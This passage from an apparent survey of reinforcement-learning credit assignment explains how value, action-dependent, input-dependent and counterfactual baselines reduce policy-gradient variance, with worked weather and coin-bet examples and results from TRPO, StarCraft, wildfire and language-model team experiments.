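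They tested the estimator on simulated control tasks using trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. For balancing a pole on a cart, averaged over 21 runs, γ between 0.96 and 0.99 and λ between 0.92 and 0.99 worked best. For a two-legged robot learning to walk, averaged over nine runs, the best ranges were 0.99 to 0.995 for γ and 0.96 to 0.99 for λ. After 1,000 updates, equivalent to 5.8 days of real time, the robot walked with a fast, stable gait. A four-legged robot also did best with a value function and λ = 0.96. When the two-legged robot had to stand up from the floor, the value function helped, but λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 performed about equally well.

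Schulman and colleagues found that the one-step error's bias was prohibitively large. They expected similar trouble from a learned Q. In principle, a learned Q could also remove the luck of the next transition, because Q(s,a) − V(s) contains no sampled outcome. But Q is harder to learn than V because it takes the action as an extra input, and it has no λ for trading bias against variance. Their results don't show how much of the benefit came from reducing environmental luck rather than the noise of the agent's own later actions.

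### Baselines that depend on the action

Another way to reduce variance is to let the baseline depend on the action as well as the state. On its own this would bias the update, as happened earlier when subtracting the expected return of the chosen action cancelled the whole difference between A and B. The remedy is to add back what the baseline removed on average. With a baseline φ(s,a), the update becomes

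(G − φ(s,a)) · ∇log π(a|s) + ∇ Σ_a π(a|s)·φ(s,a)

where the gradient in the second term treats φ as fixed. Several groups published methods of this kind in 2017 and 2018 and reported faster learning, which they attributed to an unbiased reduction in variance.

Tucker and colleagues questioned that explanation. In the variance decomposition described earlier, φ appears only in the part due to the sampled action. The best choice, φ = Q, reduces that part to zero but leaves the variance from the states visited and from later events unchanged. So an action-dependent baseline can help only if the choice of action still contributes a lot of variance after V is subtracted.

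In the weather example it contributes none. With even odds and φ = Q, the update on a sunny day after A is (11 − 6) × 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.75, the same as with V. The updates for the other three outcomes are also unchanged.

Tucker and colleagues first measured the three parts of the variance on a task in which a point moves in two dimensions, chosen because its values have nearly exact formulas. Without a baseline, the action contributed the most variance by far. Subtracting V removed most of this, and the remainder was small compared with the variance from later events. The pattern was the same on Humanoid with discounted returns.

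On Humanoid, generalized advantage estimation reduced the variance from later events, and a perfect action-dependent baseline would have brought a real improvement. But learned action-dependent baselines were no better than learned state baselines, and both were much worse than their perfect versions. Tucker and colleagues concluded that a more accurate V would help more than making the baseline depend on the action.

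That left the earlier gains to explain. They went through the published code and found that it departed from the methods described in the papers:

- Q-Prop, a method by Gu and colleagues, rescaled the main term of the update in each batch but not the correction term, which biased the gradient. Once Tucker and colleagues rescaled both, Q-Prop did about as well as plain TRPO on Humanoid and on HalfCheetah, another simulated running task. The biased version did better than either.
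- Liu and colleagues had reported variance reductions of up to six orders of magnitude in some cases. Their value function was poorly fitted, and adding an ordinary state baseline produced a comparable reduction.
- The same code fitted the baseline to a batch of data and then used it to compute the gradient from that batch. A flexible enough network can memorize the returns, which leaves no learning signal. With the order corrected, action-dependent and state baselines performed equally well. The biased original was the best version on Humanoid but unstable on HalfCheetah.

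In a fourth case, the continuous-control code of Grathwohl and colleagues had two serious errors. After Tucker and colleagues fixed them, the method no longer outperformed a state baseline.

The gains in learning speed were often real, but they came from accepting bias in exchange for lower variance. Researchers make the same kind of trade explicitly when they set λ, but here nobody had chosen it deliberately. An unbiasedness proof for a method may therefore not apply to the code that produced its results.

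Tucker and colleagues then improved V itself. The benchmark tasks end after a fixed number of steps, but most value networks were not given the number of steps left. Their version predicts an average future reward, multiplies it by the discounted time left and adds a correction for the state. Over five runs per task, it outperformed TRPO with an ordinary value function, whether or not the latter also used an extra baseline of either type. They note that their findings apply to continuous control. In a task where one wrong step sends the agent over a cliff, the choice of action could contribute much more of the variance, and an action-dependent baseline might be worthwhile.

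### Does a baseline help by reducing variance?

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), by Jincheng Mei and colleagues, argues that in at least one setting a value baseline helps mainly by making updates less aggressive, rather than by reducing variance, the criterion used so far.

The setting is the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the update according to its effect on the policy's probabilities. With one state and a preference θ(a) for each action, the agent changes only the preference of the action it took:

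- without a baseline, θ(a) increases by η·r/π(a)
- with a value baseline, θ(a) changes by η·(r − V)/π(a)

where η is the learning rate. Both versions divide by the probability of the action, so both have a variance that grows without limit as some action becomes very unlikely. Yet without a baseline the agent has a positive probability of settling permanently on an inferior action, while with one it converges to the best action with probability 1. Since the variance is unbounded either way, a reduction in variance can't account for the difference.

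Suppose A always gives a reward of 1 and B always gives 0.5, and after some unlucky early samples the agent chooses B 99% of the time. Without a baseline, another try of B raises its preference by about 0.505η, because any positive reward reinforces the action that earned it. With the baseline, V is 0.505, slightly more than B's reward, so B's preference falls by about 0.005η. If the alternatives to B were worse, its preference would still rise, but by less and less as its probability approached 1.

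The speed of this rise determines whether the agent can get stuck. Without a baseline, if the agent keeps sampling the same action, the probability of all the others shrinks exponentially, and the agent may never try them again. With the baseline, that probability shrinks no faster than about 1/t after t steps. The sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite, so the agent is guaranteed to eventually try something else. The value baseline therefore keeps the agent exploring without a separate exploration mechanism.

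The proof is convincing but covers a narrow case. The unbounded variance comes from dividing by π(a), which ordinary REINFORCE does not do. In the weather example, subtracting the baseline b* greatly reduces the variance of a REINFORCE update, to 25·p(1 − p), which never exceeds 6.25. Mei and colleagues also assume that the agent knows the true V, which a learner has to estimate.

More importantly for the question of luck, their analysis of aggressiveness assumes that each action always pays the same reward, so the only randomness is in which action the agent samples. They also prove convergence with noisy rewards, but the proof uses a learning rate proportional to the gap between the action's true average reward and V. The agent doesn't know this gap, and when it is small, the steps must be tiny.

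The two accounts are compatible because they concern different stages of learning. Variance determines how many samples the agent needs to estimate the gradient of its current policy, while the aggressiveness of the update determines what the next policy will sample. Low variance alone doesn't guarantee good learning. Mei and colleagues report that Chung and colleagues found in 2020 that some higher-variance baselines were better at keeping the agent from committing to one action too early.

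A simulation by Mei and colleagues suggests that luck can still slow learning when the aggressiveness of updates is under control. An agent had 20 actions, the best worth about 0.97 on average and the second best about 0.95. Each reward from the best action was either 3 above or 3 below its average. The agent initially chose the second-best action with probability 0.88 and used the true V as its baseline. It found the best action, as the theorem guarantees, but only after about 8 million steps.

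## Baselines that use events outside the agent's control

A state-value baseline can't correct for the weather coin, because the baseline is the same whichever way the coin lands. But the weather is known by the time the learner updates its policy. A hindsight baseline uses information like this, which arrives only after the action. The baseline is safe to subtract if the information concerns exogenous events, meaning random events that the action being credited cannot influence.

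In the weather example, the average return is 10.5 on sunny days and 0.5 on rainy days. After action A, the signal is 11 − 10.5 = +0.5 on sunny days and 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 on rainy days. After action B, it is −0.5 in both cases. These values are the true advantages. The mean square of the signal falls from 25.25 to 0.25, and the gradient estimate has zero variance because the update is always +0.25.

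### Input-driven environments

*Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) worked out the general method. An input-driven environment is a Markov decision process with an added random sequence z, the input process, which affects rewards and next states but is not affected by the agent. The paper's main example is a load balancer that assigns each arriving job to one of two servers to keep the average completion time low. The input is the sequence of arrival times and job sizes. If a burst of large jobs follows a good decision, the queues grow and the return falls below the value function's prediction. A quiet spell after a bad decision has the opposite effect.

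The input-dependent baseline b(s, z) depends on the current state s and the input sequence z from that step onwards. The agent cannot use the future part of z when it acts, but the learner can use it afterwards, taking it from the simulator that generated it or from a record made during the episode.

The proof that this adds no bias is close to the one for state baselines. Because z does not respond to the agent, the probability of seeing input z together with action a in state s is P(z|s)·π(a|s). The baseline's average contribution is therefore

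Σ_z P(z|s) · b(s,z) · Σ_a ∇π(a|s) = 0

As before, the inner sum is zero. The result holds whether or not the agent can observe the current input.

If the action does influence the input, the proof fails and the baseline can badly impair learning. Suppose the reward is 10 for sun and 0 for rain, the actions themselves carry no reward, and the chance of sun is 60% after A and 40% after B. A's expected return is 2 higher than B's. But the weather fully determines the return, so subtracting a weather-dependent baseline leaves a signal of zero every time, and the agent learns nothing. A real load balancer could have a milder version of this problem if slow service drove customers away, since its decisions would then affect later arrivals.

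Mao and colleagues also derived the input-dependent baseline with the lowest variance. It has the same form as the optimal state baseline, with the input held fixed:

b*(s,z) = E[‖∇log π(a|s)‖² · Q(s,a,z)] / E[‖∇log π(a|s)‖²]

Here Q(s,a,z) is the expected return after action a when the input is z. In practice they used the simpler V(s,z), the expected return given the state and the input. In the weather example, V(s,z) works almost as well as b*(s,z). If the agent chooses A 90% of the time, the variance of an update is 2.31 with V(s), 0.058 with V(s,z) and zero with b*(s,z).

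Neither version removes the noise from the agent's own later choices. Mao and colleagues analyse a walker on a line that takes a step of +1 or −1 at random while an outside force also pushes it by +1 or −1. The reward is the distance it moves. With γ = 0.99, their formulas give a gradient variance of about 1,250 when the baseline is the ordinary value function and about 620 when it also depends on the pushes. All the remaining variance comes from the walker's later steps. If the pushes were ten times as strong, the same baseline would remove 99% of the variance.

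### Learning the baseline and testing it

An input sequence can be hundreds of steps long, which makes V(s,z) much harder to learn than V(s). Mao and colleagues first tried an LSTM, a neural network that reads sequences, and found no significant improvement over a state baseline. Their two working methods both replay the same input several times:

- Ten value networks. The learner trains on only ten input sequences and fits a separate value network to each. No network has to read the sequence, because each one only ever sees the returns that occurred under its own input.
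- A meta-learned baseline. The learner draws a new input sequence each time and runs the policy on it several times. It starts from a shared value network, trained so that a few gradient steps adapt it to a new sequence. It adapts one copy to half of the runs and uses that copy as the baseline for the other half, then swaps the halves.

Using separate halves avoids the memorization problem that Tucker and colleagues found in published code.

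With two servers, the best policy is to send each job to the shorter queue. A standard actor-critic algorithm with an ordinary value baseline struggled to learn even this policy. The input-dependent baseline cut the gradient's variance by a factor of 50 and raised the test reward by 33%.

Mao and colleagues then tested five larger tasks on 100 input sequences that the agents had not seen in training. Two of the tasks came from computer systems: balancing jobs over ten servers of different speeds, and choosing the video quality for streaming over a mobile connection. On these two, policies trained with the ordinary baseline did worse than the best hand-written rules. Switching to an input-dependent baseline raised their reward by 25% to 33%, enough to outperform those rules.

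The other three were simulated robots: a walker in random wind, a running robot on floating tiles and an arm following a moving target. The improvement ranged from 25% to a factor of three under TRPO, and from 42% to a factor of 3.5 under PPO, a related algorithm. The meta-learned baseline outperformed the ten networks, probably because ten sequences are too few to prepare an agent for new ones. Hiding the wind from the walker lowered its performance slightly but did not reduce the baseline's benefit.

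The robot experiments did not use generalized advantage estimation, which also reduces the effect of later luck. Mao and colleagues report that adding it changed performance by no more than 5% in these environments, so it would not have closed the gap. However, they had added the wind, the tiles and the moving target to standard benchmarks themselves. The results show what the method can do when outside chance is large, but do not measure how common such conditions are. They report that Atari games have no outside input.

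### Simulator state that the agent cannot see

Some luck is settled before the agent acts, but the agent can't observe it. If the weather coin is flipped before the decision and its result stays hidden, a simulator's internal state still contains the result, and a baseline computed from this state can again subtract 10.5 or 0.5. Mesnard and colleagues list real uses of such privileged information, including the full simulator state for robots that learn from camera images and the opponent's private observations in the video game StarCraft II.

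A baseline can safely use hidden state because the agent chooses its action from its history h, the record of what it has observed and done. Given h, the action is independent of anything hidden in the current state, so the earlier proof applies. The proof does not cover the simulator's *next* state, because the action helps to produce it.

Using hidden state in a critic takes more care. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) analyses a common design in which the critic, V(s), reads only the state. It proves that V(s) can be a biased estimate of the value of the agent's history and is often not even well defined, because the agent's behaviour depends on its memory as well as on the state. In one of the paper's test tasks, the agent reaches a fork with heaven on one side and hell on the other, and a priest elsewhere can tell it which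 is which. The state includes the location of heaven but not whether the agent has visited the priest. V(s) is therefore the same for an agent that knows the way and one that has to guess, so visiting the priest appears to have no value.

Their remedy is a critic V(h,s) that takes both h and s as input. Its average over the states possible given h equals V(h), so the policy gradient remains unbiased. They tested it on eight navigation tasks with 20 runs per setting. It was the only method that solved either version of the heaven-and-hell task, and it learned faster or reached better policies than the alternatives in two shopping tasks. In the other four tasks, it matched the better of the other two critics. The state-only critic was competitive in one task; in the rest it failed, settled on a worse policy or collapsed during training.

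Baisero and Amato doubt that these gains come from extra information. They conjecture that the state is a convenient summary of the history, and that any state drawn at random from those compatible with the history would do as well. Their argument holds for a critic that replaces the sampled return, but not for a baseline, which has to match the luck that actually occurred. In the weather example with a hidden coin, a baseline that used randomly drawn weather instead of the real weather would raise the signal's mean square from 25.25 to 50.25.

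Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) proved in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that the gradient stays unbiased when the critic reads the history and any signal that depends on the current state, so the critic does not need the whole state. Adding such a signal never increases the average variance of the returns that the critic has to predict, but in practice irrelevant details can still make the critic harder to train. In one synthetic environment where the reward depended almost entirely on two hidden features, a measure of total reward during training was about 106,000 without privileged information, 123,000 when the critic also saw those two features and 119,000 when it saw the full state. The standard deviations across ten runs were 16,000 to 18,000, so the ranking is uncertain.

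An unbiased critic of this kind can still be slow to produce a good policy, and *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) includes a formal result on the basic algorithm's inefficiency.

### Replaying the same luck

A learner that controls the simulator can also compare runs that had the same luck, instead of using a baseline network. Simulators generate chance events from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed reproduces the same events. If we compare one trial of action A with one trial of action B, the difference between their returns is 11, 1, 1 or −9 on separate days, with a variance of 50, but always 1 on the same day.

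Statisticians call this technique common random numbers and have used it in simulations since the 1950s. It works through the covariance in the formula for the variance of a difference:

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2·Cov(X, Y)

*DC-Ada* (2026), a method for teams of robots, uses a shared random seed to test whether a small change to a robot's parameters is an improvement. Two nearly identical settings usually respond similarly to the same events, so their results have positive covariance, which makes the comparison more reliable. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), which compares whole systems in an economic simulation, notes that a shared seed does not help when the results are uncorrelated.

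Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, applied shared luck to a 2-billion-parameter language model learning to handle customer requests in a simulated back office. Training runs the model eight times on each request and compares each run's reward with the group's average. If all eight runs encounter the same faults, the average includes the effect of those faults and acts as an input-dependent baseline that needs no training. The baseline is unbiased if it excludes the run's own reward, because the other runs' actions are independent of that run's actions given the faults.

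Sakib tied each random draw to an event, such as the second attempt to look up a particular order, so that any run that makes this attempt gets the same fault. A plain seed would not have ensured this, because once two runs make different tool calls, the same draw can apply to different events.

At the start of training, the faults explained 33% to 38% of the variance in reward. Sakib had adjusted the simulator to make luck matter; in an early version, the share was only 3%. The model trained with shared faults completed 66.8% of test tasks under faults, against 61.8% for the one trained with independent faults, and did better in all three pairs of training runs. But the main criterion, which Sakib had registered in advance, required an advantage over the whole learning curve in every pair, and one pair fell just short.

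In a separate experiment, the grader marked 10% of correct results as failures. Sharing these errors across a group made almost no difference to the learning curve (+0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.029 to +0.033). But Sakib also measured gradients at eight checkpoints and found that shared luck reduced their variance at every one, by 21% to 30% for grader errors and by 40% to 63% for tool faults. With three pairs per condition, the study was too small to show whether lower variance speeds up learning.

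### The coin-bet example: luck that depends on the action

In the weather example, sun adds 10 whatever the agent does, but the effect of chance often depends on the action. Suppose an agent bets on a fair coin and receives +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. It currently bets heads with probability 0.9. The result of each bet is pure luck, and both bets are worth 0 on average, so both have an advantage of zero and the true gradient is zero.

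The value function is 0, so subtracting it changes nothing, and the learner makes every winning bet more likely. The coin is exogenous, since the bet cannot affect how it lands, and an input-dependent baseline is therefore allowed. When the coin lands heads, the average return is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.8, and when it lands tails the average is −0.8. The score is +0.1 after a bet on heads and −0.9 after a bet on tails. The last three columns show the change in the agent's preference for heads under different baselines:

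| Bet | Coin | Probability | Return | V(s) = 0 | V(s,z) = +0.8 or −0.8 | b*(s,z) = −0.8 or +0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 0.45 | +1 | +0.10 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| heads | tails | 0.45 | −1 | −0.10 | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| tails | heads | 0.05 | −1 | +0.90 | +1.62 | +0.18 |
| tails | tails | 0.05 | +1 | −0.90 | −1.62 | −0.18 |

All three baselines are unbiased, and winning bets are reinforced under each of them. Their variances are very different:

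| Baseline | Mean square of the signal | Variance of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| V(s) | 1 | 0.09 |
| V(s,z) | 0.36 | 0.263 |
| b*(s,z) | 2.92 | 0.032 |

Subtracting the coin-conditional value makes the signal smaller on average but almost triples the variance of the gradient. The agent usually bets on heads, so the conditional value is close to the return of that bet. Signals after a bet on heads therefore shrink to ±0.2. Signals after a bet on tails grow to ±1.8, and the learner multiplies these by a score nine times as large.

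Mesnard and colleagues proved that conditioning a value baseline on exogenous information never increases the mean square of the signal, which they call the critical component of the estimator's variance. Their theorem holds in the coin bet, but conditioning the baseline on the coin still makes the gradient noisier. The optimal baseline of Mao and colleagues never gives a higher gradient variance than the best state baseline. In the coin bet, this optimal baseline is −0.8 for heads and +0.8 for tails, the reverse of the conditional value.

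Even the optimal baseline leaves a variance of 0.032, because the update is still +0.18 when the coin lands heads and −0.18 when it lands tails, whichever bet the agent made. When the coin lands heads, betting heads was the better choice, and +0.18 is the correct gradient for that outcome. A baseline that depends on the state and the coin cannot change the average update for a given outcome, so it cannot reduce the variance below the variance between these averages.

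This limit is zero when luck shifts the returns of all actions equally, as the weather does, because the gradient is then the same for every outcome and a baseline can subtract the luck completely. When luck changes which action is better, or by how much, that part of its effect stays in the update. Many environments have both kinds of luck. For a load balancer, a burst of large jobs makes both queues longer, but it may also make the choice of queue matter more. The 50-fold reduction that Mao and colleagues measured suggests that a baseline can subtract most of the luck in their two-server task.

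Averaging over more outcomes can reduce interacting luck. With the optimal baseline, 100 bets on separate coins bring the variance down to about 0.0003. A shared seed limits this reduction, because 100 bets on the same coin leave a variance of at least 0.032. It can also make a direct comparison of the two bets noisier. On the same coin, one bet wins exactly when the other loses, so the variance of their difference is 4, twice what it would be on separate coins.

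Sakib gives a similar example in which an agent answers in groups of eight, is equally likely to be right or wrong each time, and has its correct answers marked wrong 10% of the time. Sharing the grader's error across the group makes differences in reward 9% less variable but raises the variance of the gradient by a factor of 2.2. When the error occurs, every answer in the group scores zero and the agent learns nothing from that group. Differences between groups with and without the error account for about three quarters of the remaining variance. Sharing the error did not raise the gradient's variance for Sakib's language model, because its successful runs pushed the parameters in more varied directions, so independent grading errors added more noise than shared ones.

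A critic is the other way to deal with interacting luck. An accurate Q(s,a) averages over both outcomes of the coin flip and is zero for either bet, so a learner that used it in place of the return would make no update. Subtracting Pan and Schölkopf's luck term, which here is the full +1 or −1, from the return would have the same effect. Both methods require each bet's expected return, and an error in a learned Q would bias the update.

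## Counterfactual baselines for teams of agents

For one agent in a team, the teammates' choices are a form of luck. Suppose a second agent replaces the coin in the weather example. The first agent still chooses between A, worth 1, and B, worth 0. The second agent simultaneously chooses between C, worth 10, and D, worth 0, and both receive the total as a shared reward. If each agent is equally likely to choose either option, the first agent sees the same four returns as before, and half of its updates still point the wrong way.

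The remedy is also similar. During training, the learner usually has access to every agent's actions, so it can estimate how the team would have done if a single agent had acted differently. A counterfactual baseline holds the teammates' actions fixed and averages the team's expected return over the actions that agent could have taken.

### Difference rewards

The oldest version of this idea is the difference reward, which Wolpert and Tumer proposed in 1999. It is the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received if agent i had taken a default action c:

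D(i) = r(s, a(i), a(−i)) − r(s, c, a(−i))

Here a(i) is the agent's own action and a(−i) stands for all its teammates' actions. In the example, with B as the default, the first agent receives 1 for A and 0 for B, whatever the second agent does. With A as the default, it receives 0 for A and −1 for B. Both versions give the true gradient of 0.25 on average, because the subtracted reward does not depend on the agent's own choice.

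The subtracted reward comes from an event that did not happen, so the learner needs either a formula for the reward or a simulator that can return to the same moment. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, recounts that in 2007 Tumer and Agogino ran their air-traffic simulator once more for each agent. Someone also has to choose the default action, and many tasks have no obvious one. When a job needs several agents at once, removing one often changes nothing. D++, a 2016 method, therefore adds imaginary copies of the agent and measures how the team's score changes.

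Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, avoid the need for a default action by subtracting the average reward over the agent's own possible actions, weighted by its policy. They sum these differences over the episode and use the total in place of the return in REINFORCE. If the reward function is unknown, they train a network to estimate it by regression. They report that their method can significantly outperform other multi-agent policy-gradient methods, particularly in larger teams.

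However, their proof that the method is unbiased has a gap. It treats everything the method subtracts as independent of the agent's current action, but the amounts subtracted at later steps depend on later states, which the action may have changed. Suppose an agent can open a door, and an open door gives the team a reward of 10 at the next step, whatever the agents do then. The difference reward is zero at both steps, so the agent gets no credit for opening the door.

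### The COMA advantage

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, applied the same subtraction to the action-value function, which includes later consequences such as the reward for the open door. Their method, COMA, trains one central critic to estimate Q(s, a), the team's expected return after a joint action a. The advantage of agent i is

A(i) = Q(s, a(i), a(−i)) − Σ_b π(b|h(i)) · Q(s, b, a(−i))

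where b runs over the actions agent i could have taken and h(i) is the history of what this agent has observed and done. Only training requires the critic. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own history alone.

In the two-agent example, an exact critic gives these values:

| First agent | Second agent | Q | First agent's baseline | First agent's advantage | Second agent's baseline | Second agent's advantage |
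|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 11 | 10.5 | +0.5 | 6 | +5 |
| A | D | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 6 | −5 |
| B | C | 10 | 10.5 | −0.5 | 5 | +5 |
| B | D | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 5 | −5 |

Each agent's signal now depends only on its own choice. The second agent's ±5 reflects skill here, because C is 5 better than that agent's average choice.

The baseline adds no bias, by the same proof as for a baseline that depends on an outside input z. The teammates' actions can take the place of z because the agents act at the same time and choose independently given their histories. The baseline terms are therefore zero in expectation, which leaves each agent's score times Q. The probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' probabilities, so their scores add up to the score of the joint action, and the remaining terms add up to the team's ordinary policy gradient. The proof would fail if a teammate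 could see agent i's action before choosing its own.

It also requires the correct Q. Foerster and colleagues prove that COMA converges to a local optimum, but only if the critic has a special mathematical form and learns sufficiently faster than the policy. Their experiments used ordinary neural networks for the critic.

COMA's critic takes the teammates' actions as inputs and has one output for each action of the agent in question. A single pass gives every Q in the formula, and the agent's policy supplies the weights. For five agents with ten actions each, the network needs only ten outputs. A critic with one output for every joint action would need 100,000, which would be impractical.

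### The StarCraft experiments

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit. They chose the game partly because its random events are hard to replay, which rules out computing difference rewards by simulation. Each agent could see only as far as its weapons could reach.

They compared COMA with four simpler methods. In two of these, each agent had its own critic, which saw only what the agent saw and learned either V or Q. The third had a central critic for V and used its temporal-difference error. The fourth learned both Q and V centrally and used Q − V, so it differed from COMA mainly in the baseline. These are the average percentages of battles won at the end of training, over 35 runs per method:

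| Battle | Own V | Own Q | Central V | Central Q − V | COMA | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 47 | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 58 | 67 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 18 | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 19 | 36 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

COMA had the highest average of the learned methods in every battle, and it learned faster than the Q − V version. Its counterfactual baseline added 4 to 10 points to that version's score, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the two methods' 95% intervals overlap in every battle except the one with wraiths. In the battle with three marines, centralizing the critic mattered far more than the choice of baseline.

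In the hardest battle, the average COMA team did worse than a simple rule under which every unit runs into range and attacks one enemy at a time. Foerster and colleagues compare only COMA's best runs with the best central controllers of the time, which could see the whole map, and call COMA competitive. With five marines, COMA's best run won 95% of battles, against 100% for the leading central controller. With dragoons and zealots, the figures were 65% and 90%.

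### What the baseline leaves in

The counterfactual baseline corrects only for what the teammates did at the same step. The critic has to average over everything that happens later, including the teammates' next moves and chance in the environment, and its errors can bias the update. Using the sampled return instead of the first Q in the formula would remove that source of bias, but all the later luck would then add noise to the update.

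Some luck from the current step also remains when the teammate's choice changes which action is better. In a team version of the coin bet, the second agent picks heads or tails at random, and the team gets +1 if the two picks match and −1 if they don't. If the first agent picks heads with probability 0.9, its COMA baseline is the coin-conditional value from the previous section, which almost tripled the variance of the gradient. So even with a perfect critic, COMA can be noisier than an ordinary state baseline. But this noise can fade as the team learns, because the second agent is also learning and does better by picking heads.

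Critic error is harder to detect. In the example with A, B, C and D, the second agent's choice accounts for 25 of the 25.25 units of variance in the return. A critic that ignored the first agent would therefore explain 99% of the variance, which is excellent by the usual test, but it would give the first agent no credit.

### Checking a critic's credit by replay

Moghaddasi measured this kind of error in a simulated wildfire. Eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) choose among 20 actions at each step, and the simulator can replay any moment with different actions but the same random draws. In a test under an earlier version of the rules, using independent draws instead made the variance of the one-step difference reward 934 times larger.

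The training comparison used MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, with eight runs for each learning signal. The burn score, measured on 30 new fires, is a percentage that rises the longer each part of the map burns. Teams that learned from the shared reward scored 26.6%. A reward for suppressing fire at or next to burning ground lowered this to 24.7%, and difference rewards computed by replay lowered it to 20.9%. Credit from a COMA-style critic gave 27.0%, no better than the shared reward.

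Half of the COMA-style policies had stopped learning because their action scores had moved outside a fixed limit. Removing the limit did not help. The retrained teams scored 27.3%, compared with 26.6% for new teams given the shared reward.

The difference rewards performed best despite having the same flaw as in the door example. They count only the burning that an action prevents in the current step, so an agent that clears a strip of ground gets no reward for the fire the strip stops later.

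Moghaddasi then tested four of the trained critics by replaying each of an agent's 20 actions to the end of the episode 16 times. The critics explained 91% to 95% of the variance in returns, but the credit they assigned was 9 to 16 times too large. At earlier moments, with 64 replays per action, it was 20 to 42 times too large. Each critic also assigned credit in many cases where all 20 actions led to the same return in every replay.

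Getting the overall size of the advantages wrong need not harm learning, because PPO rescales them in each batch. Ranking the actions correctly matters more. Each critic ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, which is suspicious because these units do different jobs. But even 256 replays per action, which Moghaddasi ran for one critic, were too noisy to establish the correct order. The results show that a critic can predict returns well and still assign poor credit, but they come from a single environment, so they don't show how often this happens elsewhere.

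### Removing one language-model agent

Teams of language models give the learner another way to obtain a counterfactual, because running part of the team again requires only more text generation. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, studied pairs in which a Thinker writes out some reasoning and a Solver reads it and answers a maths problem. Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer without the Thinker's message. The Thinker's credit is the difference between the two results:

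Δ = R(joint) − R(solo)

When the pair succeeds, the Thinker gets full credit if the Solver fails alone and none if the Solver also succeeds alone. The difference is unbiased provided that, given the prompt and the Solver's policy, the solo result is independent of what the Thinker wrote in the joint run. CCPO meets this condition by drawing a fresh answer from the prompt alone, but showing the Solver even part of the Thinker's message would violate it. The proof covers only the raw difference, whereas in training CCPO also divides by a standard deviation that depends partly on the run itself.

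The same method can't credit the Solver, because removing it leaves no answer. The Solver's reward instead mixes the joint and solo results, with more weight on the joint result if the Thinker has helped in the past.

A single run of the Solver alone is also a noisy baseline. Suppose the pair answers correctly 60% of the time and the Solver alone 50%, with rewards of 1 and 0. Subtracting the solo result lowers the mean square of the Thinker's signal from 0.60 to 0.50, while subtracting the pair's average reward would lower it to 0.24. The main experiments used GRPO, a training algorithm that already subtracts the average over several runs on the same prompt. Subtracting the solo result as well therefore corrects nothing further in the Thinker's signal, and the randomness of the solo run roughly doubles the variance, from 0.24 to 0.49. Any real gain over shared rewards probably comes from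 another part of the method, such as the Solver's mixed reward.

The measured gains are small. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, CCPO beat the shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 points for all four models trained with GRPO. A score of 75% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points, and each result comes from a single training run. Across all tests with GRPO, CCPO won 13 comparisons and lost 5. With GSPO, another training algorithm, it won 4, lost 3 and tied 3 when both agents used the same model. CCPO also needed extra computation for the solo runs. Li and colleagues describe the gains as uneven and advise caution about small differences.

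*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that removing an agent measures the value of its presence rather than that of the message it wrote. The paper shows that this shifts the credit of every message the agent could have written at that point by the same amount, which preserves the ranking of those messages but makes comparisons between agents unreliable.

Their own method, C3, replaces the message instead of removing it. The learner samples several alternative messages, lets the rest of the team continue from each one, and compares the average rewards. This is close to what COMA estimates, but C3 uses real continuations instead of a critic. The credit estimate is unbiased if the recorded text contains everything that affects what happens next.

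With four continuations per message, C3's ranking of the alternatives correlated at 0.69 with a reference ranking from 16 new continuations, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data. Across five training runs per method, two-agent teams scored 82.8% on MATH500 with C3, 74.5% with a shared score for the whole run and 69.3% with MAPPO. These figures come from a setting that limited responses to 512 tokens, and the gains were smaller in a test with longer responses.

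C3 is less informative in long chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split the continuations into two halves and checked whether both ranked the first agent's messages in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.64 in a team of two but 0.01 in a chain of ten, mainly because the first message in the longer chain made little difference to the outcome. The noise also grew somewhat.

### Default actions for continuous control

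COMA's baseline sums over all the actions an agent could take, which is impossible for a continuous action such as a steering angle. A learner can average over a random sample of actions instead. Huang (2027), in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, objects that the critic may have seen too few examples of the sampled actions to value them correctly. Huang's method, SAFE, returns to the idea of a default action but draws it at random from the actions the agent has already taken:

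A(i) = Q(s, a(i), a(−i)) − Q(s, c, a(−i)), with c drawn from the agent's stored experience

As the agent settles into a way of driving, its default action shifts to match. In a test with three cars, two learned to steer left around obstacles, and their typical default changed from roughly straight ahead to a left turn.

Huang also claims that averaging over sampled actions biases the gradient. This is doubtful, because a baseline adds no bias when the learner draws the samples independently of the action taken, even if the critic estimates their values poorly. The same argument justifies SAFE's own default.

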